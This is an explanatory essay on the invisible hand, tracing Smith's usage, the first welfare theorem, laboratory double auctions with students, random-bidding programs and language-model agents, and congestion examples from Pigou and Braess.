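# Whether a market's invisible hand leads to good outcomes when agents' interests only partly coincide

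## The claim about the invisible hand and the conditions behind it

The invisible hand is a metaphor for how people who pursue only their own interests can produce a result that is good for all of them, without anyone planning it. The phrase comes from the Scottish moral philosopher Adam Smith (1723–1790). Economists now mostly use it for the claim that prices in competitive markets lead buyers and sellers to use resources efficiently, with no central authority telling anyone what to make or buy. One can make a similar claim about any group whose members each follow their own ends, such as drivers choosing roads, companies setting prices, or computer programs trading on their owners' behalf.

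Economists have proved a version of the claim under conditions they can list exactly. Smith's own version was narrower, and he gave no proof.

### What Smith wrote

The better-known passage is in Book IV of Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in a chapter on the duties and bans that kept foreign goods out of Britain. Smith thought nearly all of them useless or harmful. He argued that a country's capital limits how much industry it can support, so a ban on imports can only move capital from one use to another. He also thought the owner of the capital could judge its uses better than any statesman. To show that the owners' choices also serve the country, Smith made two points about how a merchant invests.

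One of Smith's points is that merchants like to keep their capital near home, where they can watch it, know whom they are trusting, and know the law if somebody cheats them. His example is an Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon and brings back fruit and wine. With half his capital in each foreign port, the merchant is uneasy enough to route some of the goods through Amsterdam and pay for loading them twice. Smith held that capital kept at home employs more of the merchant's countrymen. His other point is that merchants want profit, so they put their capital where the produce will be worth most. The nation's revenue is the total value of that produce, so each merchant raises it as far as he can while thinking only of his own gain. Here Smith described the merchant as "led by an invisible hand to promote an end" that he never had in mind.

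Smith specified that his argument about merchants staying near home holds only where foreign trade pays about the same as domestic trade. If merchants everywhere prefer their own country, Britain gains from the caution of British merchants but loses from the caution of Dutch ones, and Smith did not compare the gain with the loss. He also hedged his conclusion, writing that self-interest "frequently" serves society better than good intentions do. The same chapter includes cases where people pursued their own interests at the expense of others. Merchants and manufacturers live close together in towns and can easily combine, and Smith suspected them of having invented the import restrictions at everyone else's expense. A Dutch manufacturer who set up a woollen works at Abbeville made it a condition that nobody open a rival within thirty leagues. *The invisible hand that never was*, from the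 College of Coastal Georgia, counts 70 examples of self-interest doing unintended harm to society in the first three parts of Smith's book.

The earlier passage, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), describes a proud landlord who looks over his fields and imagines eating the whole harvest, though his stomach holds no more than a peasant's. The rest goes to the people who cook for him, look after his palace and make his trinkets. Smith concludes that the rich thus bring about "nearly the same distribution of the necessaries of life" as an equal division of the land would have done. This is a claim about who gets what, which the modern version does not address, and it is the weaker of Smith's two arguments. The size of the landlord's stomach determines how much food is left over but not who receives it, and the poor have a share only as long as the landlord wants their work. Smith filled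 this gap by appealing to Providence, which he said had not forgotten those it left without land.

*The Treatment of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Wight, 2007) adds a third use of the phrase, from an essay on the history of astronomy, where "the invisible hand of Jupiter" is what superstitious people see behind thunder. Wight also argues that Smith wanted output and employment in Britain to grow, rather than efficiency in the modern sense. Smith supported a legal ceiling of 5 percent on interest to keep capital away from spendthrifts and speculators who would have paid more for it, so he probably did not trust the market to allocate capital. Wight quotes another image from *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that fits Smith's position better than the invisible hand does. In it, society is a chess-board on which every piece moves by a principle of its own. The game goes easily when the pieces' own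 motions agree with the ones the legislature wants, and miserably when the two are opposed. Good results in this picture depend on a fit between private motives and public rules.

### How the phrase became a general thesis

Twentieth-century economists gave the phrase its present meaning. Kennedy, in *Adam Smith and the Invisible Hand*, dates the change to the 1930s and 1940s and the decades after, when economists used Smith's modest metaphor to support mathematical models of markets and Friedrich Hayek linked it with "spontaneous order", order that arises without anyone designing it. Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics*, which first appeared in 1948 and went through 19 editions, was responsible for much of this change. Kennedy (2010), in *Paul Samuelson and the invention of the modern economics*, recounts that Samuelson tied the phrase to perfect competition, in which no buyer or seller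 is big enough to affect the price, and attributed to Smith the view that individual selfishness leads to the "best good of all". Samuelson later presented Smith as a forerunner of the modern welfare theorems, though he thought the doctrine of the invisible hand had done almost as much harm as good.

Enthusiasm for the invisible hand came from the University of Chicago, though not at first. According to AdamSmithWorks' *Inventing the Invisible Hand* (2018), Frank Knight and Jacob Viner, who taught there in the 1930s, resisted one-sided readings of Adam Smith, and Viner stressed how much room Smith had left for government. Their students read Smith more narrowly. George Stigler called self-interest the "crown jewel" of *The Wealth of Nations*. Milton Friedman used the invisible hand to claim both that prices can coordinate the voluntary actions of millions of people and that governments should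 therefore leave those people alone. In 1980, about three million viewers watched his television series *Free to Choose*, which he had wanted to call *The Invisible Hand*.

Scholars still disagree about how far all this departs from Smith. Grampp (2000), in *What Did Smith Mean by the Invisible Hand?*, confined the phrase to a merchant whose choices add to domestic capital and so to the nation's defence. A reply, *Adam Smith's Invisible Hands*, calls this too narrow and argues that the phrase fairly symbolizes many processes by which societies prosper in ways nobody intends or understands. Resolving that dispute would not settle whether the general thesis is true. The thesis needs separate support, beginning with a clear account of when people's interests coincide.

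### Interests that partly coincide

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on how people and machines could cooperate better, sorts situations by how far the parties want the same thing. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one party's payoff raises everybody's. Under pure conflicting interest, as in chess, one party's gain always comes with another's loss. Mixed-motive interactions cover the wide range between these extremes, where the parties' interests partly coincide and partly conflict.

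The range between pure conflict and identical interests is very broad. If two players have two options each, and each player ranks the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games. In the overwhelming majority, the players have at least some interest in common. With a third player, pure conflict almost disappears, because two of the three can usually gain by joining forces against the other. This count doesn't show how often people play these games, but Dafoe and colleagues believe pure conflict is relatively rare in real life too.

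In an ordinary sale, the buyer's and seller's interests partly coincide. Suppose a seller would sell a desk for anything above $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100. Both gain from a deal at any price in between, so they share an interest in trading. They disagree about the price, because every extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer.

Game theorists predict what self-interested parties will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of an equilibrium with a bad outcome. Ann and Ben each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other. The payoffs here come from Dafoe and colleagues, with Ann's first in each cell.

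| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Ann defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Ben defects, she gets −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. She does better by defecting either way, and so does Ben, who faces the same payoffs. They both defect and get 0, though each would get 1 if both cooperated. Neither can do better by switching alone, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in the game.

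Neither Ann nor Ben has made a mistake. They know all the payoffs, and talking beforehand would change nothing, because each gains by defecting whatever the other has promised. A conditional commitment would help. If Ann can bind herself to cooperate if and only if Ben does, Ben gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so he cooperates. Cooperation can also become an equilibrium if they meet repeatedly with no fixed end, because each can punish a defection in later rounds.

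The trouble arises because a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 0.5 but lowers the other player's payoff by 1.5, whatever the other does. Economists call this harm an externality, an effect of one party's choice on others that the party neither pays for nor is paid for. If defectors had to compensate the other player for the harm, they would lose 1 by defecting, and nobody would do it.

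### Pareto efficiency and total surplus

Both players agree that mutual defection is a bad result, so it is easy to judge. Most comparisons are harder, and economists use two standards for them.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto efficient. This includes the outcome in which Ann defects while Ben cooperates, leaving him with −0.5, because any other outcome would be worse for Ann. The same is true with their roles reversed. Pareto efficiency rules out only waste, so an economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto efficient, provided that giving anything to the others would make the owner worse off.

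Total surplus is the sum of all buyers' and sellers' gains from trade, measured in money. The sale of the desk creates a surplus of $40, the difference between what the desk is worth to the buyer and to the seller. If the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are dollars, they add up to $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 when one player exploits the other, and $0 for mutual defection, so total surplus can rank the outcomes that Pareto efficiency leaves unranked.

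Total surplus doesn't show who gets the gain. The desk yields the same $40 whether it sells for $61 or $99. Total surplus also measures people's wants by how much they are willing and able to pay. A rich household may pay more for a second heater than a poor household can pay for its first, and total surplus is then larger if the heater goes to the rich one. A larger surplus means that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. The sum covers only buyers and sellers, so it leaves out anyone else the trade affects unless their gains and losses are added.

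### The first welfare theorem

The first welfare theorem, now the main support for the claim about the invisible hand, is that under certain conditions every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which the amount people want to buy equals the amount others want to sell, when everyone takes prices as given. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto stated the result in 1906, and Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu later gave it its modern proof.

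The proof is short, and an economy with two people and no production is enough to illustrate it. Ann starts with 10 apples and Ben with 10 loaves of bread. Apples and loaves cost $1 each, so Ann and Ben each own goods worth $10. Suppose that at these prices each would most like to have 5 apples and 5 loaves. Ann sells 5 apples and buys 5 loaves, Ben does the reverse, and everything offered for sale is sold. Could any other division of the same apples and loaves be better for Ann and no worse for Ben?

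1. Ann's new bundle must cost more than $10. Otherwise she could have bought it, and she would have done so, since she likes it better than the one she chose.
2. Ben's new bundle must cost at least $10. If it cost $9, Ben could have bought it, spent the spare dollar on a little more of something, and ended up better off than he is.
3. The two new bundles together must therefore cost more than $20.
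4. But all the apples and loaves there are cost exactly $20. The new bundles contain more than exists.

The same steps work for any number of people and goods. Write *p* for the list of prices, *e*ᵢ for what person *i* starts with and *y*ᵢ for what that person would get under the supposedly better allocation. Then *p*·*y*ᵢ ≥ *p*·*e*ᵢ for everybody, with strict inequality for anyone who is better off. Summing over everyone gives *p*·Σ*y*ᵢ > *p*·Σ*e*ᵢ. But a feasible allocation contains no more of any good than there is, so at nonnegative prices it cannot cost more than everything there is. This is a contradiction, so no such allocation exists. With production, the proof also uses the fact that firms already choose the most profitable plan at the going prices, so no other plan would yield output of greater net value.

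Nobody in this argument needs to know or care what anybody else wants. Ann needs to know only her own tastes and two prices. That part of the popular thesis is mathematically true, but only under certain conditions, each of which is needed at a particular step in the proof.

- *Price-taking.* Step 1 treats the prices as fixed whatever Ann does. If she owns the only apples and knows it, she may do better by holding some back to keep the price up. She then forgoes sales from which both sides would gain, because selling one more apple would mean accepting less for all of them.
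- *A market for everything that matters.* The proof works by adding up costs. Where people care about something that has no price, such as the time they lose in traffic, a rearrangement can give them more of it without making anyone's bundle dearer, and the total in step 3 need not exceed what there is.
- *No externalities.* Steps 1 and 2 assume that people's well-being depends on their own bundles alone. If Ben burns wood under Ann's window, she could be better off with exactly the goods she has now, provided that he burned less. No purchase open to her in the apple and bread markets would bring that about. (An externality is in effect a missing market, so this condition overlaps with the one before it.)
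- *Known quality.* Step 1 takes Ann's choice as proof that she could afford nothing better. A buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one may pass over the better car at the same price.

Step 2 also needs people to want at least a little more of something, and they nearly always do. The condition on quality is much more demanding. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that where information is imperfect or some markets are missing, competitive equilibria are in general inefficient, and that a government that knows no more than the traders could in principle make some people better off and nobody worse off. Real markets always fall short of the conditions somewhere, but the conditions are only sufficient for efficiency, and a market may come close to it without meeting them all. The theorem does not give the size of the loss when a condition fails, so economists have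 to estimate it case by case.

Even when every condition holds, the outcome can be bad for some people. If Ann starts with all the apples and all the bread, they don't trade, the allocation is Pareto efficient and Ben goes hungry. The second welfare theorem addresses this problem by showing that any Pareto efficient allocation can arise as a competitive equilibrium after a suitable redistribution of what people start with. This requires stronger conditions, chiefly that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that production has no economies of scale. The redistribution must also not depend on anything people do, or it will change their behaviour, and governments rarely know enough about individuals to carry it out.

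### Four questions about any equilibrium

Both theorems describe an economy already at an equilibrium. Judging whether self-interest will serve an actual group of people, firms or programs requires asking four questions, and a reassuring answer to one doesn't settle the others.

- *Is there a good equilibrium?* In the prisoner's dilemma, played once, there is none. In a market that meets the conditions of the first theorem, any competitive equilibrium is good by Pareto's standard, though the theorem does not guarantee that one exists.
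- *Is it the only one?* The same depositors may leave their money in a bank or all rush to withdraw it, and either can be an equilibrium.
- *Will the agents reach it?* If everybody takes prices as given, nobody is left to set them, and the theorem contains no account of how the right prices come about. Economists have had to put traders in laboratories to find out whether they discover them. Dafoe and colleagues point out that moving to a better equilibrium is often harder than staying in one. People who already cooperate know from experience that it pays, while people who do not have to imagine the better arrangement together or stumble on it.
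- *Whose welfare counts?* Dafoe and colleagues separate the perspective of an individual who wants to do well among others from that of a planner who cares about a whole population, and a planner still has to decide who belongs to the population. Let Ann and Ben be rival shopkeepers, for whom cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other. Their equilibrium is then bad for both of them and good for their customers, and laws against price-fixing exist to keep them in it.

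## Buyers and sellers in a double auction: whether trading reaches the efficient price

The first welfare theorem leaves open whether traders reach a competitive equilibrium on their own. Economists have studied this question most closely in the double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices and either side can accept the other's. Stock exchanges, commodity exchanges and wholesale electricity markets run on versions of it. The laboratory version is about as favorable to the invisible hand as a market can be, because every unit of the good is the same, all traders know what a unit is worth to them, and nobody outside the market gains or loses from a trade.

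### How the auction works

A buyer's offer is a bid, and a seller's is an ask. A common version of the auction runs like this:

1. Any trader may name a price. Everyone can see the highest bid and the lowest ask so far.
2. A higher bid replaces the standing bid, and a lower ask replaces the standing ask. Less attractive offers have no effect.
3. If a new bid reaches the standing ask, the two traders deal at the ask. If a new ask comes down to the standing bid, they deal at the bid.
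4. Those two leave the market, and the others carry on until time runs out.

Suppose the best bid is $1.60 and the best ask is $2.30. One buyer raises the bid to $1.90, a seller lowers the ask to $2.05, and another buyer accepts it.

Vernon Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962) begins with a market of 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each trading at most one unit per round. Each buyer had a private maximum price, and each seller had a private minimum. On both sides, these limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents.

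At $2.00, the six buyers with limits of $2.00 or more are willing to buy, and the six sellers with limits of $2.00 or less are willing to sell. At $2.25 there would be five buyers and seven sellers, and at $1.75 there would be seven buyers and five sellers. The competitive equilibrium is therefore six trades at $2.00.

The total surplus is the sum of the gains when the buyer with the highest limit trades with the seller with the lowest, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. The first pair gains $3.25 − $0.75 = $2.50, and the following pairs gain $2.00, $1.50, $1.00, $0.50 and nothing, which makes $7.50. Other pairings among the same twelve people give the same total, because the prices cancel out. But the total depends on which people trade. If the buyer with the $1.75 limit gets a unit that the $3.25 buyer would otherwise have had, surplus falls by $1.50. Smith pointed out that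 all 22 people could even trade, each buyer with the seller who had the same limit, which would produce eleven deals and no surplus.

No trader can work out that the price should be $2.00, because that takes all 22 limits and each trader knows only one. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek treats this as the normal condition of an economy and argues that prices pool knowledge that no single person has. In his example, if a source of tin fails or somebody finds a new use for it, tin becomes more expensive, and the users who can most easily do without it buy less. They don't need to know why the price rose. A planner who wanted the same result would have to collect what every user knows about its own needs and substitutes, and much of that knowledge concerns particular times and places and never gets into statistics.

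Hayek explained why the right price would be so useful, but not how traders find it. According to Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, laboratory markets answer that question. In the first attempt, in 1948, Edward Chamberlin had people walk around a room and haggle in pairs. They traded at erratic prices and obtained only part of the available surplus.

### What Smith's students did

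Vernon Smith changed Chamberlin's market so that each offer went to the whole room and the group played several rounds with the same limits, so people could learn from earlier prices. He gave each student a card with a private limit. Anyone could raise a hand and call out a price, and anyone on the other side could accept. Rounds lasted five to ten minutes, and Smith made one or two calls for final offers before closing. In the market of 11 buyers and 11 sellers, the students traded as follows.

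| Round | Average price | Price spread | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.80 | 11.8% | 5 |
| 2 | $1.86 | 8.1% | 5 |
| 3 | $2.02 | 5.2% | 5 |
| 4 | $2.03 | 5.5% | 7 |
| 5 | $2.03 | 3.5% | 6 |

The standard deviation of prices around $2.00 fell from about 24 cents to 7 cents, or from about 12% to 3.5% of $2.00, although traders' limits would have allowed prices anywhere from $0.75 to $3.25.

Smith gave no efficiency figures, but we can calculate some from his records. In round 5 the six buyers with the highest limits traded with the six sellers with the lowest, so the students obtained the whole $7.50 surplus. In round 4 one extra buyer and one extra seller also traded. Every price in the experiment lay between $1.70 and $2.25, so they must have been the buyer with the $1.75 limit and the seller with the $2.25 limit. Their trades reduced the surplus to $7.00, or 93 percent of the maximum.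 In each of the first three rounds, one of the six buyers and one of the six sellers did not trade, which did not reduce the surplus if both had limits of $2.00.

Eleven students a side were enough for prices to approach the prediction, even though they were haggling over every price. The theorem's condition that everybody takes prices as given had seemed to require a huge number of traders. Smith ran ten such experiments with different limits, and in eight of them prices moved strongly towards the prediction.

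In one of the two exceptions, every seller had the same limit of $3.10, so the predicted price left sellers with no profit. They held out for more, and the price settled about 20 cents above the prediction. Smith had not paid the students, relying on their goodwill. When he reran the market and paid them their profits plus a sum for each completed trade (he suggested five cents), every deal in the third round was at exactly $3.10.

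In the other exception, Smith changed the rules so that only sellers could name prices. The predicted price was $2.25. Early in the first round, five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80, then saw others buy for as little as $2.00. After that, buyers refused high offers, and prices stayed mostly below the prediction. When Smith let buyers name prices again, prices immediately moved back towards equilibrium.

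He kept the limits fixed from round to round, though they seldom stay fixed in real markets. In one experiment with graduate students, he waited until prices had settled to within 1 percent of the prediction, then handed out new cards with higher limits for buyers. Prices overshot, and two sellers whose costs were too high made sales. By the next round, no such sellers did. A market whose conditions changed every round might be unsettled much of the time.

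### Traders that pick prices at random

Students try to make a profit and learn from what they see. To find out how much of the result depends on that, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the students with programs that did neither. The idea came partly by accident. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that students in his course on program trading found it hard to write trading strategies and asked him to enter one of his own. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line strategy in which a seller asks a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random price between zero and the unit's value. The programs had no memory, and their only restriction, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint, was that they never proposed a deal at a loss.

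Six buyer programs and six seller programs that could not trade at a loss obtained about 99 percent of the possible surplus, nearly the same as business students in the same market. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for it. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that the pattern held in five markets with different limits, and that efficiency was lower when the programs could trade at a loss.

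Buyer programs that bid at random still bid more on average when their limits are higher. The auction gives priority to higher bids, so the buyer who values the unit more usually gets it. In the market with limits from $0.75 to $3.25, a buyer with a limit of $3.25 bids about $1.63 on average, and one with a limit of $1.00 bids $0.50.

Sunder also describes a simple model that shows how much each rule contributes. One buyer values the good at 1, one seller can supply it at no cost, and a crowd of other traders would reduce the surplus if they took part. If an authority hands out the good at random, expected efficiency can fall to zero as the crowd of buyers grows. Making offers binding and giving priority to higher bids raises expected efficiency to at least 75 percent. Letting sellers as well as buyers name prices raises that minimum to 81 percent. The minimum is this high because the rivals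 who value the good least, and so would waste the most surplus by winning it, are the least likely to win. Repetition also matters, because in a single round a random bid meets a random ask only half the time, so half the gain is lost.

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat disagree for two reasons. First, they argue that the budget constraint, which keeps traders from trading at a loss, reflects the traders' own interest and is not a market rule. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than the buyer has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to that buyer, because the exchange doesn't know that value. Second, random traders' prices never settle. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices was 8.53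 with random traders and 1.70 with people. It was 1.74 with programs that used past offers to estimate how likely each price was to succeed, then chose the most profitable one. *Zero is Not Enough* likewise finds that adding a little simple learning to random traders brings their prices much closer to human prices.

Gjerstad and Shachat are right about the budget constraint, and the simulations without it support them. Much of the original finding still holds, though. Avoiding losses is a very weak form of self-interest, and under these rules it was enough to get nearly all the surplus, but not a stable price. The traders also needed many attempts. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes the repeated fresh draws that Gode and Sunder's programs had. Without them, avoiding losses no longer ensures efficiency, the choice of market rules matters, and learning helps a great deal.

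### Language models in Smith's market

Random traders also have the advantage that they never hold out for a better deal, as cleverer traders can. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the bids and asks, into Smith's market of 11 buyers and 11 sellers.

Each experiment had five rounds of up to 300 turns. On each turn, the software randomly picked an agent that had not yet traded and asked whether it wanted to name a price. The agent knew its own limit, the standing bid and ask, and the history of offers, and had instructions to make as much profit as possible. All 22 agents in a market ran on the same model. Struski and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran each market ten times. The table gives the average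 number of trades, price spread, and share of the $7.50 that the agents obtained.

| Round | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5; 27.6%; 79% | 5.4; 24.7%; 83% | 2.6; 20.1%; 47% |
| 2 | 5.7; 18.2%; 86% | 4.6; 20.6%; 70% | 3.8; 22.1%; 59% |
| 3 | 5.7; 12.6%; 89% | 3.9; 25.7%; 66% | 3.0; 18.6%; 56% |
| 4 | 5.8; 13.6%; 89% | 3.3; 20.9%; 58% | 2.2; 18.8%; 36% |
| 5 | 6.2; 11.7%; 91% | 4.1; 28.1%; 72% | 3.5; 15.6%; 67% |

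None of the three models matched Smith's students. Only the smallest model improved steadily, and its price spread in the last round was about the same as the students' in their first. GPT-5.4 did worst. In its fourth round, the agents obtained about $2.70 of the $7.50 available.

The agents lost most of this money by moving one cent at a time. Beating the standing offer by a cent gives an agent the best offer while giving up almost nothing, so the step looks sensible to that agent. But a $2.00 gap between bid and ask takes about 200 such steps to close, and the market has only 300 turns for six trades. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited for the gap to close before trading. Gemini agents accepted standing offers that were still about 50 cents from their own side's best, so they traded more. GPT-5.4 mini was in between because its buyers took larger steps. Nearly 40 percent of their improvements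 were larger than 25 cents, while over 90 percent of its sellers' improvements were a single cent. This difference probably also explains why its average price, which fell from $2.33 to $2.13, never reached $2.00.

The auction has a small, artificial externality. All the agents share the 300 turns, so an agent that passes up a profitable deal to gain another cent uses up a turn that others needed, without compensating them.

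How far this carries over to real markets depends on the time limit. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have brought more trades, but argue that a market is less efficient until it converges. That's fair, but their agents also had less warning of the close than Smith's students. The instructions mentioned a cap on orders without giving its size, and nobody made a final call. An agent that doesn't know when the market will close can't easily judge whether holding out for another cent is worth the risk of missing the deal. The result for the small model doesn't show that smaller models make better traders, since only one pair of models came from the same family and the experiment wasn't designed to test size.

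Struski and colleagues also warn against taking high prices among LLM agents as proof of collusion, since agents that don't collude may fail to reach the competitive price too.

### Agents that know each other's values

Hayek's traders get by with very little information. Having more does not always help them, because the other traders also learn things and change what they ask for. More information does help a single decision-maker, who can always ignore what he has learned.

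Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten newer and older models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in a simpler double auction. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time and could not revise it. The software ranked the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest, then matched them in that order. A pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask, and trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the ask. Each model played all six roles in 30 markets.

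In one condition agents knew only their own value or cost. In another they also knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, and in a third they knew everyone's exact figures. Erdogan and colleagues mostly compare rankings with exact figures. These are the shares of the possible surplus that five of the models obtained:

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
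| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash, did worse with exact figures. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and the agents would have had more than 99 percent of the surplus if every profitable match had gone through. Matches failed because buyers now bid less than sellers asked. With exact figures, sellers on every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers on all but one model bid further below their values.

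Suppose a buyer values a unit at 80 and a seller's cost is 40. If the buyer bids 70 and the seller asks 50, they trade at 60 and gain 20 each. But a buyer who knows the seller's cost might think a bid of 45 is enough, while a seller who knows the buyer's value might ask 75. Either price would be reasonable if the other trader accommodated it, but with both prices they don't trade. If both name the same price, anywhere from 40 to 80, that is a Nash equilibrium. These equilibria are all efficient, but the traders have to choose the same one without talking.

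The pattern across markets fits this explanation. Exact figures did the most harm where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, which left more to compete for. Where that gain was small, several models, including GPT-6 Sol, completed more trades with exact figures than with rankings. Mixing models didn't remove the problem. Erdogan and colleagues paired four models in all six combinations, with one model playing the buyers and the other the sellers, and each combination lost between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points. Exact knowledge is more useful when a good deal is hard to find. In a separate test, where two agents swapped ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models gained more in total with exact values than with rankings.

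Each agent had only one chance, so those that asked for too much could not ask for less afterwards. The losses would probably be smaller in a continuous auction. Erdogan and colleagues also set the models to a low level of reasoning effort.

Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained between 58 and 83 percent of the surplus in Smith's market and 97 percent in the sealed auction with rankings. Traders in Smith's market can improve their offers a cent at a time, which a sealed auction doesn't allow. The markets differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but the gap suggests that Gemini's trouble in Smith's market had more to do with the rules than with an inability to trade.

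### Several markets at once

All these auctions were for a single good. In a whole economy, the price of one good affects how much people can spend on others, and prices may fail to settle even if nobody holds out for a better price.

The textbook account of how an economy finds its prices goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. An auctioneer announces a price for every good, and people report how much they would buy and sell. The auctioneer then raises the prices of goods in shortage and lowers the prices of goods in surplus, and nobody trades until every market balances. Sunder calls this a fiction, since real markets rarely work that way. In 1960 Herbert Scarf showed that the process may never reach balancing prices, even when it is followed exactly.

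Scarf's economy has three people and three goods. Ann owns a crate of apples, Ben a crate of bread and Cleo a crate of cheese. Ann wants apples and bread in equal amounts, and more of one is no use to her without more of the other. Ben wants bread and cheese in the same way, and Cleo wants cheese and apples. If all three crates cost the same, each person sells half their crate and buys half of another, and supply equals demand in every market. This is the only competitive equilibrium, and it is Pareto efficient.

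Now suppose the auctioneer starts with apples at $2 a crate and bread and cheese at $1.

- Ann's crate is worth $2, which buys her two-thirds of a crate each of apples and bread.
- Ben's is worth $1, which buys half a crate each of bread and cheese.
- Cleo's is worth $1, which buys a third of a crate each of cheese and apples.

Together they want one crate of apples, 1⅙ crates of bread and ⅚ of a crate of cheese, so the auctioneer raises the price of bread and lowers that of cheese. Eventually bread costs $2 and the other two goods $1, but then cheese is short and apples are left over. Cheese then becomes the expensive good, followed by apples again, and the cycle repeats.

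The auctioneer's procedure provably never stops. If each price changes in proportion to the shortage or excess of its good, the sum of the squared prices and the product of the three prices stay constant. Starting from $2, $1 and $1, the squares always add up to 6 and the product is always 2. The equilibrium prices are equal, but three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would have a product of about 2.83, so the auctioneer can never reach them. Ann, Ben and Cleo take every price as given and report their wants honestly. All the conditions of the first welfare theorem hold, so the equilibrium would be efficient, but the procedure never reaches it.

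However, people can sometimes reach an efficient outcome even when prices haven't settled, as the random traders had already suggested. Gjerstad and Shachat point to a 1975 result by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter about people who keep proposing trades at random, but only trades that would leave them no worse off. In an economy without externalities, and under fairly weak further conditions, they reach a Pareto efficient allocation in finite time, with no auctioneer and no equilibrium price. Which efficient allocation they reach depends on the order of the proposals, so who gets what depends largely on luck. But when Sunder and Antoni Bosch-Domenech linked several double auctions through traders who carried stocks of goods from one market to another, the discipline of each market weakened and efficiency fell.

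## Drivers choosing routes: how much is lost when delay has no price

Drivers who look for quicker routes tend to settle into an equilibrium, unlike the auctioneer in Scarf's economy, who never finds the good equilibrium that exists there. But the drivers' equilibrium may make everyone's trip longer than necessary, because a driver who joins a busy road delays the others a little and pays nothing for this externality. The first welfare theorem doesn't measure the loss when one of its conditions fails, but for traffic, theorists can sometimes calculate an upper limit on it in advance.

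### Two roads between two towns

The English economist Arthur Pigou used a pair of roads to explain the problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In a common modern version, 1,000 drivers travel from one town to another. The wide road takes an hour however many people use it. The narrow road takes *x* hours if a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do and an hour if they all do.

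The narrow road never takes more than an hour, and it takes less if anyone stays on the wide one. So everyone takes the narrow road and spends an hour driving. If 500 of them took the wide road, they would still need an hour, but the other 500 would need only half an hour, and the average would fall to ¾ of an hour. Nobody would be later, so the equilibrium is not Pareto efficient. But the better arrangement wouldn't last, because anyone on the wide road could save nearly half an hour by switching.

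Each extra car adds 3.6 seconds (a thousandth of an hour) to every trip on the narrow road. When 500 cars are already there, a driver who switches to it saves about 30 minutes and delays the others by a total of 30 minutes (500 × 3.6 seconds). When 900 cars are there, the next driver saves about 6 minutes and delays the others by a total of 54. That driver still gains by switching, because the 54 minutes of delay fall on other people.

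### A new road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess found that adding a road can make every trip longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers go from Start to End, either through A or through B:

- Start to A takes 1 minute for every 100 cars on it, and A to End always takes 45 minutes.
- Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and B to End takes 1 minute for every 100 cars on it.

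The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. Driving from Start to B through A takes at most 40 minutes, even if all 4,000 cars do it, while driving there directly takes 45. Driving from A to End through B also takes at most 40 minutes, compared with 45 on the old road. Everyone therefore drives from Start to A to B to End, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. The old routes are still open, but they now take 85.

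As in the prisoner's dilemma, taking the new link is each driver's best choice whatever the others do, yet all of them would be better off if nobody could take it. Drivers can't avoid the loss by ignoring the link, because the others' use of it slows the old routes.

A planner who controlled every car would send 500 of them over the link. Those 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and the rest in 67½, for an average of about 64.7 minutes. Even under this ideal control, the link saves drivers less than 20 seconds on average, while under free choice it adds 15 minutes to every trip.

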